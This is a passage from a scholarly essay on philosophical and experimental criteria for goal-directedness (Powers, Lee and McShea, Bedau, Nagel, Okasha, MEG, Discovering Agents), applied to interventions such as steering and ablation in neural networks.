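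If the statue tilts much less than she predicted, she looks for the cause. She may find an iron rod bracing it from behind, in which case her prediction was wrong and the rod fully explains the resistance. Or she may find that the base tilts the other way at every push, by just enough to cancel the effect. The base's movement may then be the output of a control system.

The experimenter still has to find out what the system senses, and Powers's method is to look for a sensor and block it. In his story, she covers a photocell near the statue, but this only switches on the floodlights, and the statue resists pushes as before. She then disconnects four strain gauges in the base, and the statue tilts. The system had been sensing where the weight rests on the base, which is related to, but different from, the tilt she had guessed. If she had found no sensor, Powers would have considered control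 unproven, however firmly the statue stood.

Comparing expected and observed change also measures how good the control is. The controller with a gain of 9 let through a tenth of each disturbance. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, estimated a minimum gain of typically about 30 for people keeping a bar of light still on a screen, so only about 3% of the disturbance got through.

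An experimenter who guesses wrong about which variable is being controlled has to try another, and can easily overlook the right one. Powers had people watch three drifting cursors and hold one of them still with a handle that moved all three. The handle's movements had a correlation of only about 0.1 with the position of the controlled cursor, but typically −0.995 with the invisible disturbance acting on it. Someone using correlations to find what drives the handle would therefore rule out the cursor that the person was controlling.

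*Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, Abbott et al., 2011) describes a program that uses this effect to identify what a person is controlling. A ball on the screen drifts sideways, changes shape and rocks up and down, and a single slider affects all three. The person silently picks one of them to hold constant for a minute. The program then compares how strongly each aspect correlates with the slider, and it almost always identifies the right one. The correlation is weakest for the controlled aspect, because the slider cancels the disturbance there and leaves little variation. Each of the other two is the sum of the slider's effect and an unrelated disturbance, so it partly follows the slider.

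The controlled variable can also be a relation between things. The person at the three cursors could keep the first level with the second, so both would wander while the difference between them stayed the same. An experimenter who tested each cursor separately would conclude that the person was controlling nothing.

One disturbance is rarely enough to identify a goal. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* gives the example of Mr. Smith walking down the street. He may be exercising, calming down after an argument with his wife, breaking in new shoes or going to buy a newspaper. If he turns down a ride, that fits the first three explanations equally well. Lending him an old pair of shoes would better distinguish among those three.

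Powers's test carries over quite well to neural networks, where blocking a sensor is easier than in an animal. Experimenters did something close to this when they removed the direction of the destination from the taxi network's activations, which made most of its longest rides fail.

### Moves and distances inside a network

Lee and McShea think their measures apply in any space of possible states, including the temperature of a house and patterns of neural activity. They also consider an "idea space" for human thought, though they admit it isn't obvious how to define one. For an agent in a maze, the usual definitions still work after an internal edit, because the agent still takes steps and the goal is still some distance away. If the target and the route are in the activations or in a text, the experimenter has to define four things again.

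A move could be the change from one layer to the next, one forward pass to the next, or one sentence to the next. Single tokens are a poor choice for a language model's answer, because a word like "the" moves the answer neither toward the question nor away from it, and P has no category for neutral moves. Sentences, or whole attempts at an answer, are better units.

Distance is harder to define. The straight-line distance between the edited activations and those of an undisturbed run can be badly misleading. In the toy agent at the fork, the activation (3, 1) means left. The activation (1, 3) is only 2.8 units away and means right, while (30, 10) is 28.5 units away and still means left. A better distance would count only differences that affect the result, such as the gap between the two numbers in the toy agent. For a language model's answer, it could be the number of points by which a judge's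 score falls short of 100.

The choice of distance also affects R. On a line, half of all random steps lead closer to the goal. In a space with 8,192 dimensions, nearly every direction is almost at right angles to the direction of the goal, so if random steps are a tenth as long as the remaining distance, only about three in a million lead closer. With a chance rate this low, P is practically equal to G/N, and a network that approached the target on half of its moves would score 0.5. A fairer baseline would use steps the network takes when it has no reason to approach this target, for example while processing unrelated inputs.

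The natural starting point would be the state just after an edit, and a stronger edit would put the network further from its target. Q would then reflect how much longer recovery takes as the edit gets stronger. But some runs never recover, so they have no path length. Leaving them out would repeat the problem with the bacteria on a larger scale, since Llama-3.3-70B seldom restarted and improved its answer under steering.

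This definition works only for edits that stop. Steering that continues throughout an answer is more like the magnetic field that keeps pulling on the bacterium, so it belongs in R. Lee and McShea also assume that the system stays the same during a measurement. An ablation that lasts for the whole run breaks this assumption if the score mixes moves from before and after it. The experimenter can still score the intact and ablated networks separately and compare the results.

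Whether two routes count as different depends on how finely one describes them. Kodaj discusses an objection by the philosopher Andrew Woodfield, who argued that a fine enough description can make any behaviour look plastic. For example, a rat that finds the food from only one starting position would still find it if a single molecule in that position were shifted. If that counts as a second starting position, the rat could succeed from thousands more. Kodaj replies that one must describe the end state and the activity leading up to it in equally fine detail.

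Woodfield's trick is very easy to apply to neural networks, because even a rounding error in one activation would count as a new route. Kodaj's rule excludes this. If the target is boxes on marked squares, the route is a series of squares, and the Sokoban agent did take a different one. If the target is a high probability for "Rome", the route runs through the components that produce it, and a backup component that takes over from an ablated one is a different route. The toy agent with a spare copy of its first number can also switch to a backup, but its path through the corridor stays the same.

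## Why returning to a target is not enough

Hardly anyone would say that a marble in a bowl of syrup has a goal, but it scores higher than a bacterium or a person on Lee and McShea's measures of persistence and plasticity. It creeps straight toward the bottom from wherever it starts, which gives it a perfect 1 on both.

A marble's movements can even match a controller's. After a disturbance, the gentle controller halved its distance from 91 at each step. A marble in syrup of the right thickness also halves its distance from the bottom every second. Someone who saw only the distances couldn't tell which system had produced them.

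Bedau (1992), in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem. His other stock example is a damped pendulum, which friction brings to rest. It is plastic because it ends up hanging straight down wherever someone lets it go, and persistent because it returns there after every gust of wind. Excluding every system that settles into an equilibrium would exclude some that do have goals. In mammals, for example, the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, together keeping the blood at about 90% water.

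One response is to accept that marbles and pendulums have goals. Nagel thought that the term would then apply to almost every process and be superfluous. Bedau adds that defective systems would count as directed at the wrong goal. For example, a broken thermostat that always heats the room to 35 degrees would have 35 degrees as its goal.

Whether a system has a goal doesn't depend on people's interest in where it ends up, though another response is that it has a goal only if people take such an interest. Animals that nobody has discovered yet have goals, and caring where the marble ends up doesn't give the marble a goal.

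### Nagel's condition and its variants

Nagel's solution was to require independent variables. Within limits, any value of one variable must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. A marble in a bowl fails this test because its position determines the force that pulls it back. Nagel doesn't make clear which variables have to be independent, so Bedau tries several readings.

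Requiring a goal-directed system to depend on two independent variables of some kind does not rule out pendulums. Bedau imagines one pendulum that hangs from a rubber band, whose length changes with the temperature, and another that hangs from a balloon, where gravity varies slightly with altitude. Each depends on two independent variables, but neither is goal-directed. Most real pendulums are like this to some extent, so the condition excludes only idealised ones.

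Requiring two independent restoring forces excludes both of these systems, since only gravity brings them back. But it doesn't exclude a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath, which has two such forces and still has no goal.

Requiring coordination would exclude gravity and the magnet, but it would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, which plainly form a goal-directed system. The kidneys and muscles don't coordinate, since each responds directly only to the concentration of water in the blood.

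Nagel might instead have meant that the disturbance must be independent of the restoring force. This excludes all the pendulums, but it also excludes nearly everything with a goal. When a goal-directed system works properly, its restoring force matches the disturbance, so the two can't be independent.

Nagel therefore made an exception for any balance that the system itself brings about. His example is the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine spins a pair of weighted arms. As it speeds up, the arms swing outward and reduce the steam supply. If someone unhitches the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. No law of nature links the two, so the balance must come from the way the machine is built.

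Bedau replies that the marble's return also depends on structure, since shattering the bowl removes the force that brings the marble back. This reply seems too quick, because a shattered bowl leaves no restoring force to vary, whereas the arms of an unhitched governor can still spread to any angle at any speed. Bedau could improve the example by replacing the bowl with an electromagnet whose current depends on a sensor that tracks the marble. The current and the position could then vary separately if someone cut the wire. But most people would probably agree that this device does control the marble's position.

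A more general difficulty is that natural laws apply to the governor as much as to the marble. McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, sees no principled way to separate lawlike processes from others. Nagel partly accepted this and, according to Suppes (2012) in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, was content to define independence relative to the laws known at the time. Under that definition, a process could stop counting as goal-directed when physics advances. Nagel had pointed out that people before Newton regarded falling bodies as goal-directed.

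The last condition Bedau considers is that the causal connection between disturbance and restoring force must not be simple and direct. His counterexample is a pendulum with a rubber band and an electromagnet, hung from the bob of another pendulum. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge determines the length of the rubber band. The causal connection is now complicated, but the device still has no goal.

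The contraption doesn't quite meet the condition, though. The traffic affects the pendulum but isn't affected by it, so the path from a push on the pendulum to the force that opposes the push is as short as before.

### Does feedback exclude the marble?

Bedau mainly addresses definitions based on behaviour. He says in a footnote that definitions based on internal mechanisms such as negative feedback face similar problems, but doesn't argue the point there. Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, takes the opposite view, that pendulums and balls in bowls are clearly not negative feedback mechanisms. He regards feedback as one way of meeting Nagel's condition, since it is hard to think of a feedback system whose controlling variables aren't independent.

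When the controller with a gain of 9 had a false reading of its own output, it corrected an error that didn't exist. A marble can't be made to do this, because it has no reading of its position separate from the position itself. The only way to make it roll back to the centre is to move it off-centre.

However, the word "feedback" also covers systems that have no reference value. When the Earth's climate warms, rocks weather faster, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air and cools the climate again over hundreds of thousands of years. This is negative feedback with a long, indirect causal path, but nothing in it holds a reference temperature or compares the actual temperature with one. The cybernetic account can exclude the climate only if it requires a reference and a comparison as well as a loop. That requirement seems right for experiments on networks, because it gives researchers something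 definite to look for.

### Value to a beneficiary

Bedau thinks no purely causal condition will work, because goal-directedness requires value, which the marble's behavior lacks. A woodpecker's search for grubs is good for the woodpecker, and a governor is good for the people who use the engine, but a marble settling in a bowl needn't be good for anyone.

Bedau tests this idea by imagining two cases in which the marble has a use. In one, a creature's organ of balance is a marble-like object in a bowl-like one. In the other, people place a marble in a bowl on a surface to check whether the surface is stable. The marble moves as it did before, but now it has a function and is part of a goal-directed system. He denies that the added complexity explains the difference, since a complicated solar system could also contain a simple equilibrium system without either having a goal.

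He presents value as a necessary but not sufficient condition. He says even requiring value is a little too strict, because it may be enough that someone believed or intended the behaviour to be of value.

*The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) relates a case from Rosenblueth and Wiener that counts against Bedau. A weapon might be organised so that it pursues innocent people, correcting its course whenever they move, even though nobody intended this and it benefits nobody. Bedau could say that the weapon gets a goal from what its designer did intend, but that goal would not be the pursuit of innocent people.

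A trained network easily passes Bedau's test if its users count as beneficiaries, as they do for the steam engine. But the test is then useless for interpreting an intervention, because users benefit from a correct answer whether the network corrected an error or had a spare copy of the information. The test also depends on facts outside the network, which no edit to the network's activations could reveal.

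The condition would be more informative if networks had interests of their own. For Bedau, something is good for a thing if it promotes, or is part of, interests the thing has regardless of what anyone else values. He thinks plants pass this test, since water makes a plant better off whether or not anyone cares about the plant. The vortex in a draining bathtub fails, even though it also needs water to keep going.

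Bedau doesn't explain what the difference is, which he says would take a theory of value. One candidate is self-maintenance. As McShea summarises the view of Mossio and Bich, an organism continually regenerates itself and the constraints that make this possible, so its parts act on their own behalf. An ordinary trained network doesn't maintain itself in this way. People and their computers keep its weights in existence, and solving a Sokoban level doesn't contribute to that. People do tend to keep networks that perform well and delete the others, but they also keep steam engines that work well and scrap the rest. By this standard, such a network serves its users' interests and has none of its own. A theory that based interests on something else, such as experience, might give a different answer.

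### Direction from outside

McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock are willing to accept the marble as goal-directed. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024), they explain persistence and plasticity by a field, a large structure that surrounds a smaller entity and guides it. A homing torpedo moves through the sound field of its target ship. The sound redirects the torpedo whenever it strays, and the torpedo can start from anywhere within range. A dung beetle needs to roll its ball of dung in a straight line away from the pile before other beetles steal it. On uneven ground, it keeps its course by using the Milky Way as a reference.

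In McShea's field theory, a field must be physical, extend beyond the entity's immediate surroundings and stay stable for longer than the entity takes to move. A billiard ball that strikes another is not a field, because it acts only on the ball it hits. McShea offers the theory as an empirical claim about how goal-directed systems work, not a definition, so a counterexample weakens it less than it would weaken a definition. He says the theory is "unembarrassed" by the ball in the bowl, which he accepts has a goal to a small degree.

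That degree can't come from persistence and plasticity alone, since the marble in syrup has perfect scores for both. McShea suggests that a complete measure might also include the complexity of the field and how precisely the entity can follow a path. *Teleology* describes another option, going back to Nagel and Braithwaite, in which the degree depends on the range of disturbances a system can overcome. The marble scores low on this measure because it recovers only while it stays in the bowl.

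Field theory corrects a bias in the cybernetic account, which concentrates on the torpedo's electronics and gives little attention to the sound it follows. An entity can get its information from the field, but its target also depends on what is inside it. Two thermostats in the same room, set to 18 and 22 degrees, respond to the same air temperature but have different targets. McShea accepts that a field's effect depends on the entity. A neon sign draws people toward a restaurant and moths toward the sign itself, while coyotes keep away.

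This is still useful for experiments on networks. After an experimenter edits the activations, the Sokoban board or the question put to a language model is still something like a field, because it is stable and the network can draw on it at every move or token. If recovery depends on this outside guidance, the network should fail to recover when the experimenter hides the board or the question after the edit.

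### Direction from a program

The biologist Ernst Mayr called behaviour teleonomic if a program inside the system guides it toward a goal. His main example of such a program was DNA. The marble has no program, so its behaviour is not teleonomic by his definition.

Suppes reports three objections from Nagel to defining goal-directed processes by the programs that control them. People don't normally mention programs when they define such processes, and the concept doesn't seem essential. Control by a program isn't sufficient either, because a program controls the knee-jerk reflex, which shows no persistence. Nagel also found it hard to apply Mayr's distinction between closed programs, which are fixed from the start, and open ones, which can take in new information. In an earlier *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited and Other Essays*, Suppes agreed with him that we attribute goals to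 behaviour without being able to examine the program behind it.

Researchers can examine a neural network, but this does little to rescue Mayr's criterion. If the program is the full set of weights, every network has one, including a network with random weights. If the program is some smaller part that specifies the goal, the criterion just requires the network to represent its goal, and the word "program" adds little.

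### Goals that nothing can reach

Returning to a target isn't necessary for having a goal, either. The philosopher Douglas Ehring described a man called Smith who tries to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light. Smith has a goal, but it is impossible to reach, so his behaviour can't be plastic in the sense of reaching it from different starting points. Ehring later wrote a paper on such cases, *Teleology and impossible goals* (1986).

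Goals that merely happen to go unmet are easier to handle. If a cat waits at a mousehole and no mouse appears, one can say that the cat would have chased and caught a mouse if one had appeared. This answer is incomplete, as Tugby shows. The cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream, though it wasn't waiting for cream, and it might have abandoned the mouse if its owner had offered it salmon. For Smith the answer fails altogether, because under the actual laws of physics he wouldn't succeed in any circumstances.

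Ehring also describes a bird of prey that regularly misses slightly and wounds its victims without killing them. An observer who inferred the bird's goal only from the outcome it reliably reaches would conclude that it aims to wound. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama similarly hold that any teleological explanation must allow for error.

Error control accounts for both the Smith and pin-hunter cases with an internal reference. The ship's reference can be a speed it will never reach, and the bird can have a reference for killing but a faulty way of acting on it.

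Language models can face impossible goals in ordinary use. If someone asks a model to prove a false mathematical statement, it may try one approach after another and keep returning to the problem after digressions. Smith's persistence can still be measured, because each increase in speed brings him closer to the speed of light. But the distance to a proof that can't exist is undefined, so P and Q are undefined for the model. An experimenter would need another target, such as staying on the topic.

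### Bowls in activation space

A network's activations can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per activation. A bowl in this space would be a region where later computation brings activations displaced by an edit back toward where they would have been without it. Physicists call the bottom of such a bowl an attractor. McShea notes that Heylighen identifies goal-directedness with movement toward attractors in a mathematical space, but also requires some autonomy or agency.

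The arithmetic is simple for a language model's running sum, to which each layer adds an amount f that depends on the current total. Suppose an edit shifts the total by a small amount e, and f changes by s for each unit of change in the total. After the layer, the shift is

new shift = (1 + s) × e.

If s is 0, the layer does not respond to the edit, which passes through in full. If s is −0.5, the layer cancels half of the edit, so three such layers in a row would reduce a shift of 8 to 4, then 2, then 1. If s is positive, the shift grows. A real total has thousands of numbers, so s becomes a matrix, and the same layer can shrink edits in one direction and amplify edits in another.

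An output can also stay the same when nothing restores the original activation. The toy agent at the fork goes left whether its activation is (3, 1) or (2.5, 1.5). A small displacement persists but doesn't change the move. A later layer would have to cancel the displacement for the activation to return to (3, 1).

Nagel's distinction between laws and structure is clearer for neural networks than for steam engines. The arithmetic that doesn't depend on the weights corresponds to natural law, and the learned weights are the structure. In most language models, for instance, each layer first rescales the running total to a standard size. If an experimenter doubles every number in the total, the layer still works from almost exactly the same values, even if the weights are random. This compensation is as automatic as the marble's return to the bottom of its bowl. Compensation that appears only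 with trained weights passes Nagel's test more easily, though training could also produce a mechanism as simple as the bowl.

An experimenter could check several of the proposed conditions by intervening, with varying success.

| Condition | Possible check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent variables | none needed | nearly every network passes |
| Independent restoring forces | ablate one compensating component and see whether another still compensates | spare copies pass |
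| Coordinated restoring forces | weaken one component and see whether another does more | both may simply respond to the same total, as kidneys and muscles respond to the same blood |
| Balance due to structure | keep the edit, but patch the compensating component with its activations from an unedited run | finds a link, but not necessarily a comparison with a target |
| Indirect causation | trace the steps between edit and recovery | no number of steps is enough |
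| Guidance by a field | hide the question or the board after the edit | a network with a memory may no longer need it |
| Value to a beneficiary | none | depends on interests, not activations |

Patching the compensating component keeps it from responding to the edit, much as disconnecting a governor keeps it from correcting an engine's speed. If recovery stops while the rest of the network works normally, that component was responding to the edit or its effects. But a component that merely cancels any unusual activation would also pass this test.

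Correcting an error that doesn't exist would be better evidence of control. Suppose an experimenter thinks that some activation in a language model tracks how far the answer has drifted from the question. While the answer is still on topic, the experimenter sets that activation to the value it normally has during a digression. If the model is a controller, it should now "correct" a good answer, perhaps by apologising and starting again, just as the simple controller made a needless correction when its reading was false. A bowl can't be tested this way because it has no separate error signal to falsify. An apology alone wouldn't be enough, because the edit might have triggered only the words, much as stimulating the motor cortex triggers a movement. The correction would also have to depend on the target, so that the same edit made the model return to probability when the question was about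 probability, and to the Colosseum when it was about the Colosseum.

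## Rival criteria: representation, mistakes, history and prediction

If a network corrected a nonexistent error, and the correction depended on its target, it would meet the cybernetic criterion. Many philosophers and scientists would still hesitate to credit it with a goal, because they define goals differently. Some require a representation of the outcome, or the possibility of making a mistake. Others look at the history behind the behaviour, or ask only whether assuming a goal helps to predict it.

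Part of the disagreement is about what "goal" means. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, separates three uses of the word. In the debate Nagel took part in, a goal is an end point that a process reliably reaches despite disturbances, so a tadpole's development into a frog has one. Researchers who study animal minds reserve "goal-directed" for behaviour that stems from a mental representation of the outcome. An insect that flies toward light has a goal in the first sense but not the second. Evolutionary biologists treat an organism as if it were an agent trying to survive and reproduce. They may write that a worker honeybee eats other workers' eggs because she wants the queen's offspring reared instead, but they mean only that evolution favoured the behaviour.

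The evolutionary use makes sense only if the organism's traits mostly serve the same end. In Okasha's example of a breakdown, an ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it, as the parasite's life cycle requires. The rest of the ant's behaviour still serves the ant. A steered language model is similar, since much of its computation still responds to the question while the added direction pushes its output toward another subject. There may be no good answer to what the single goal of such a system is.

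### Representation and the devalued food

On the representational account, an act is goal-directed if a representation of its outcome, together with something like a belief about how to get it, causes the act. Okasha thinks a workable account has to look inside the system in roughly this way, because behaviour alone doesn't settle which goal a process has. People often pursue something only briefly, so they score badly on persistence, but their acts are still goal-directed because a representation of the outcome causes them. Okasha answers Nagel's objection about programs that nobody can see by saying that how we recognise goal-directed behaviour needn't be what makes it goal-directed.

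The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two tests to separate goal-directed acts from habits. Okasha explains them with rats that press a lever for food. In outcome devaluation, the experimenter makes the food less attractive and checks whether the rat presses less. In contingency change, the experimenter makes the food depend on a different action, and a goal-directed rat should be able to learn this.

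Devaluation has to happen away from the lever, or the rat could learn that pressing leads to something nasty. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* describes one way to do it. Rats that had learned to press levers for food pellets and a sugar solution got one of the two for 15 minutes and then an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. On the alternate day they got the other food and a harmless injection. The experimenters repeated this five times, with the levers out of reach.

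*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* reports a version in which the experimenters devalued one food by letting the rats eat their fill of it. The rats then had access to both levers for five minutes, but neither produced food. Whichever drug treatment they had received, they pressed less on the lever that had previously delivered the devalued food (F(1,27) = 26.33, p < 0.001). Since no food arrived, the rats couldn't have learned anything new about what pressing did, so they had to combine what they already knew about the lever with what they now felt about the food.

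*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* reports that rats pressed a lever out of habit. Rats with an aversion to the food visited the food tray less, so the devaluation had worked, but they pressed the lever as before in the unrewarded test. When pressing produced food again, devalued rats in the saline group pressed less. The researchers explain this as the unpleasant food directly punishing the habit. A rewarded test would therefore have made a habit look goal-directed.

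Okasha finds the contingency test too strict because an animal might act on belief-like and desire-like states without being able to work out that doing x would get it y. He prefers a vaguer standard, under which behaviour is goal-directed if it is so flexible and complex that we can't feasibly explain it without such states.

That standard is easy to misapply, as his own example of the *Portia* spider shows. The spider makes detours to reach its prey, even when it loses sight of the prey, and it seems to scan the terrain before setting off. Experiments showed that it follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of vision. A network that makes a detour after an edit could be following a rule just as simple.

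An experimenter can answer this objection with a devaluation test inside the network. Suppose some activations seem to represent an outcome and its value. The experimenter edits them to lower the value, then checks every action that leads to the outcome, including first steps taken far from it. If all of these actions become rarer while actions leading elsewhere continue, the represented outcome was guiding them. If only the final step changes, the edit probably reached an output pathway. If nothing changes, the edit may just have been too weak, like the single-layer patches in the grid world, so the experimenter needs independent evidence that it lowered the value, like the evidence from the food tray.

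Freezing the weights prevents learning through weight updates during this test, but a network with memory may still pick up new information as it acts, so the unrewarded test is worth using for such networks.

### Mistakes and who sets the standard

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, object to defining goal-directedness by what explains it. They argue that requiring beliefs or a genetic program in advance prejudges questions biologists are still investigating, such as whether birds build nests by simple rules. They start instead from the fact that goal-directed action can go wrong. It can come too late, stop too early or be aimed at the wrong object.

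Their main example is blood clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, have no receptor for injury, so they respond to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that a torn blood vessel exposes. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a marker. Animals also stop eating in response to markers, such as a stretched stomach. Nutrients take hours to reach the tissues, so an animal that ate until its tissues had enough would eat far too much. Relying on markers makes mistakes possible. For example, the same amino acids on a fatty plaque can set off a clot in an artery that has no wound.

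Requiring a system to represent its goal or be capable of mistakes rules out a marble in a bowl, which has no marker for the bottom and can't make a mistake. This is an advantage over accounts that identify a goal with the state a system settles into. As Barandiaran and Rama point out, those accounts imply that no system could fail and that the ultimate goal of every living thing is to die.

An edit that triggers a needless correction, as in the test with a false error signal, would produce the same kind of mistake in a network as the plaque does in platelets. But burnt toast can cause a false alarm in a smoke detector, and few people would say that the detector has a goal of its own.

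It's also unclear what makes the response a mistake. Hill and colleagues stress that the marker's physical structure doesn't settle this, since a very different molecule might work equally well and a slightly different one might be fatal. A response is a mistake if it doesn't serve the goal, so one has to know the goal first. They begin with survival goals, such as preventing fatal blood loss, which they think nobody disputes. This works for platelets, but a network's survival doesn't depend as directly on its answers.

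Barandiaran and Rama give the standard a deeper source in self-maintenance. They think even a single habit has a basic form of it, because each repetition strengthens the nerves and muscles that make the next one more likely. On their account, an agent is a web of habits that depend on one another, and an error is a failure of coordination that can endanger the web. A network with frozen weights lacks even the basic form of self-maintenance, because running the network doesn't change its weights. Barandiaran and Rama allow that an artefact may be goal-directed toward ends that its designer or user assigns, so their theory doesn't conflict with a finding that a network uses error to control something. But they deny that the assigned ends are the artefact's own, which is close to what Bedau's value condition suggested for networks.

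Their requirements for how an act unfolds are more useful to an experimenter. The goal must shape the act from the start, and the system must be able to adjust to disturbances along the way. The system should move on once it succeeds, and if it fails, it should adjust its method, switch to another or give up the attempt for something that fits its wider aims. A faulty washing machine that keeps repeating the same program meets none of these requirements.

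Barandiaran and Rama apply these requirements to an error that infants make at around 8 to 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy in place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it in place B while the infant watches. After a few seconds' delay, the infant reaches for A again. This is a mistake, but the reach is still goal-directed. If the box at A moves during the reach, the infant changes course to follow it. Infants who don't find the toy look more at the people around them, and psychologists report that some then go straight to B. Someone who saw only the reach for A would conclude that the goal was to reach A.

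The same checks apply to a language model that returns to the question while steering continues. It counts in favour of goal pursuit if the model stops restarting once its answer is on topic and tries something different when a correction fails. A model that kept apologising for a good answer would be more like the washing machine.

### A history of success

According to the philosopher Larry Wright, behaviour is directed at a result if it tends to produce that result and occurs because it tends to produce it. The marble meets only the first condition. It rolls to the bottom, but not because it tends to end up there. A salmon swimming toward a home stream that has dried up meets both, because the conditions concern what such behaviour tends to achieve, even if it fails this time.

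Training seems to give a network the right kind of history, because it changes the weights to make moves that led to reward more likely. The Sokoban agent pushes boxes toward the marked squares because pushing them there solved levels during training.

Language models have a more mixed training history. Their first and longest training adjusts the weights to predict the next token of existing text, and later training typically rewards good answers. When a model returns to the question after a digression, it may do so because returning led to good answers, or because human writers usually return to the point. Wright's criterion therefore leaves open the rival explanation that the model is just continuing the text, and the dispute becomes one about what in training produced the behavior. Ordinary training also doesn't include adding directions to the activations, so a model's ability to recover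 from such steering is at best a by-product of learning to recover from more ordinary mistakes.

The usual objection to the historical criterion is that a system's history makes no difference to what it can do now. If two networks had identical weights, but one was trained and the other was assembled by chance, every edit would have the same effect on both, yet only the trained one would have a goal. A defender can accept this and say that history explains why the mechanism exists, which present behaviour can't. That seems right, but then no edit to activations can count for or against the criterion, and a test has to intervene on training instead. An experimenter could train a second network without any reward for reaching the target, and if it behaved the same way, success at reaching the target wouldn't explain the behaviour.

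Edits and training records can also reveal different things. Okasha relates Wright's example of freshwater plankton, which move up and down during the day. Experiments with artificial light show that they do this to keep the light around them roughly constant. Wright called the constant light the goal and the benefit of maintaining it the function. He thought the benefit was a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks it is more likely something like avoiding predators. Similarly, an edit can show which quantity a network controls, and the training record can show why training favored controlling it.

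### Goals as good predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we may attribute beliefs and desires to a system whenever doing so helps to predict its behaviour, an approach he called the intentional stance. It applies even if the system has no internal representation of a goal, and it avoids having to decide whether the system "really" has a goal. Okasha notes that for Dennett there is no sharp line between real goals and as-if goals.

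MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The experimenter first chooses a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. The next step is to predict how an agent with that utility function would act, at every level of competence from random to perfect. For a single decision, the predicted probability of an action is

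p(action) = exp(β × U(action)) / sum of exp(β × U) over all actions,

where U is the expected utility of the action. The number β is the level of competence. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes nearly certain. Among all policies that achieve a given expected utility, this one is the most random, so it builds in no assumptions beyond the goal and the competence. With n available actions, the score is

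MEG = the average of [log p(action) − log(1/n)], using the β that makes it largest.

The average is over the system's actual behavior. For a series of decisions, the terms are summed, and U has to include the value of later steps.

In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares, with cheese on the left or the right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting β is log 2, because exp(β) is then 2, exp(−β) is 0.5, and 2/2.5 = 0.8. The average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Choosing at random would give log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

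Lee and McShea's persistence for the first mouse would be (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6. Both persistence and MEG are 0 for a random mouse and highest for a perfect one. They differ for a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, which has a persistence of −1 but a MEG of 0.69, because its behaviour is as predictable from the utility function as the perfect mouse's. This could mislead researchers in an intervention experiment, because an edit that turned the 80% mouse into one that avoids the cheese 80% of the time would leave its MEG at 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple remedy, which is to make MEG negative when the system does worse than random.

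They also tested how the score depends on the difficulty of the goal. In a small windy grid world, an agent that played optimally scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, but only 16.8 when it was three squares long and 18.9 when it was four. A longer goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. But when an algorithm searched for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, the scores stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the goal region, so a goal narrower than the whole region predicted its moves better.

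Used as a definition, MEG would count the marble as goal-directed if we treat it as choosing a direction at each moment, because the hypothesis that it is trying to reach the bottom predicts its choices perfectly. Dennett can answer that physics predicts the marble just as well, so the intentional stance adds nothing. That answer isn't available for MEG, which compares the goal hypothesis only with random behaviour. For the same reason, MEG can't distinguish a network that corrected an error from one with a spare copy of the information.

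The choice of variables also matters a great deal. Any deterministic system is perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions if the experimenter allows a peculiar enough utility function. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would tell us little. The target has to be a later effect of the text, such as whether the user's program runs.

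They also admit that MEG describes behaviour only in the situations the system normally encounters, and suggest that interventions could separate true goals from spurious ones. A true goal should still predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Before the edit, "it takes the short path" and "it gets the boxes onto the marked squares" predict the Sokoban agent's behaviour about equally well, but afterwards only the second does. This is evidence that the agent pursues a goal rather than following a fixed route, though the edit itself supplied part of the new route.

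### Adapting when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly blocks the water well, but it wouldn't change its size for a wider pipe, so it isn't an agent under this definition. The definition thus excludes accidental success, which could be mistaken for a goal if we measured only present behaviour.

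In their example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped three times out of four, that probability would fall to 0.3, so a mouse that had learned of the change would choose left. This is close to Dickinson's contingency test, which also changes what an action leads to.

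By this definition a thermostat isn't an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would keep running it as the room got colder. The 1943 torpedo would presumably fail the same test if someone reversed its rudder. The definition therefore excludes the standard examples of control by error, which a cybernetician will consider a serious objection. Kenton and colleagues reply that the thermostat's makers would have designed it differently for a cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, they count the training process of a neural network as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, whereas the frozen policy generally isn't one.

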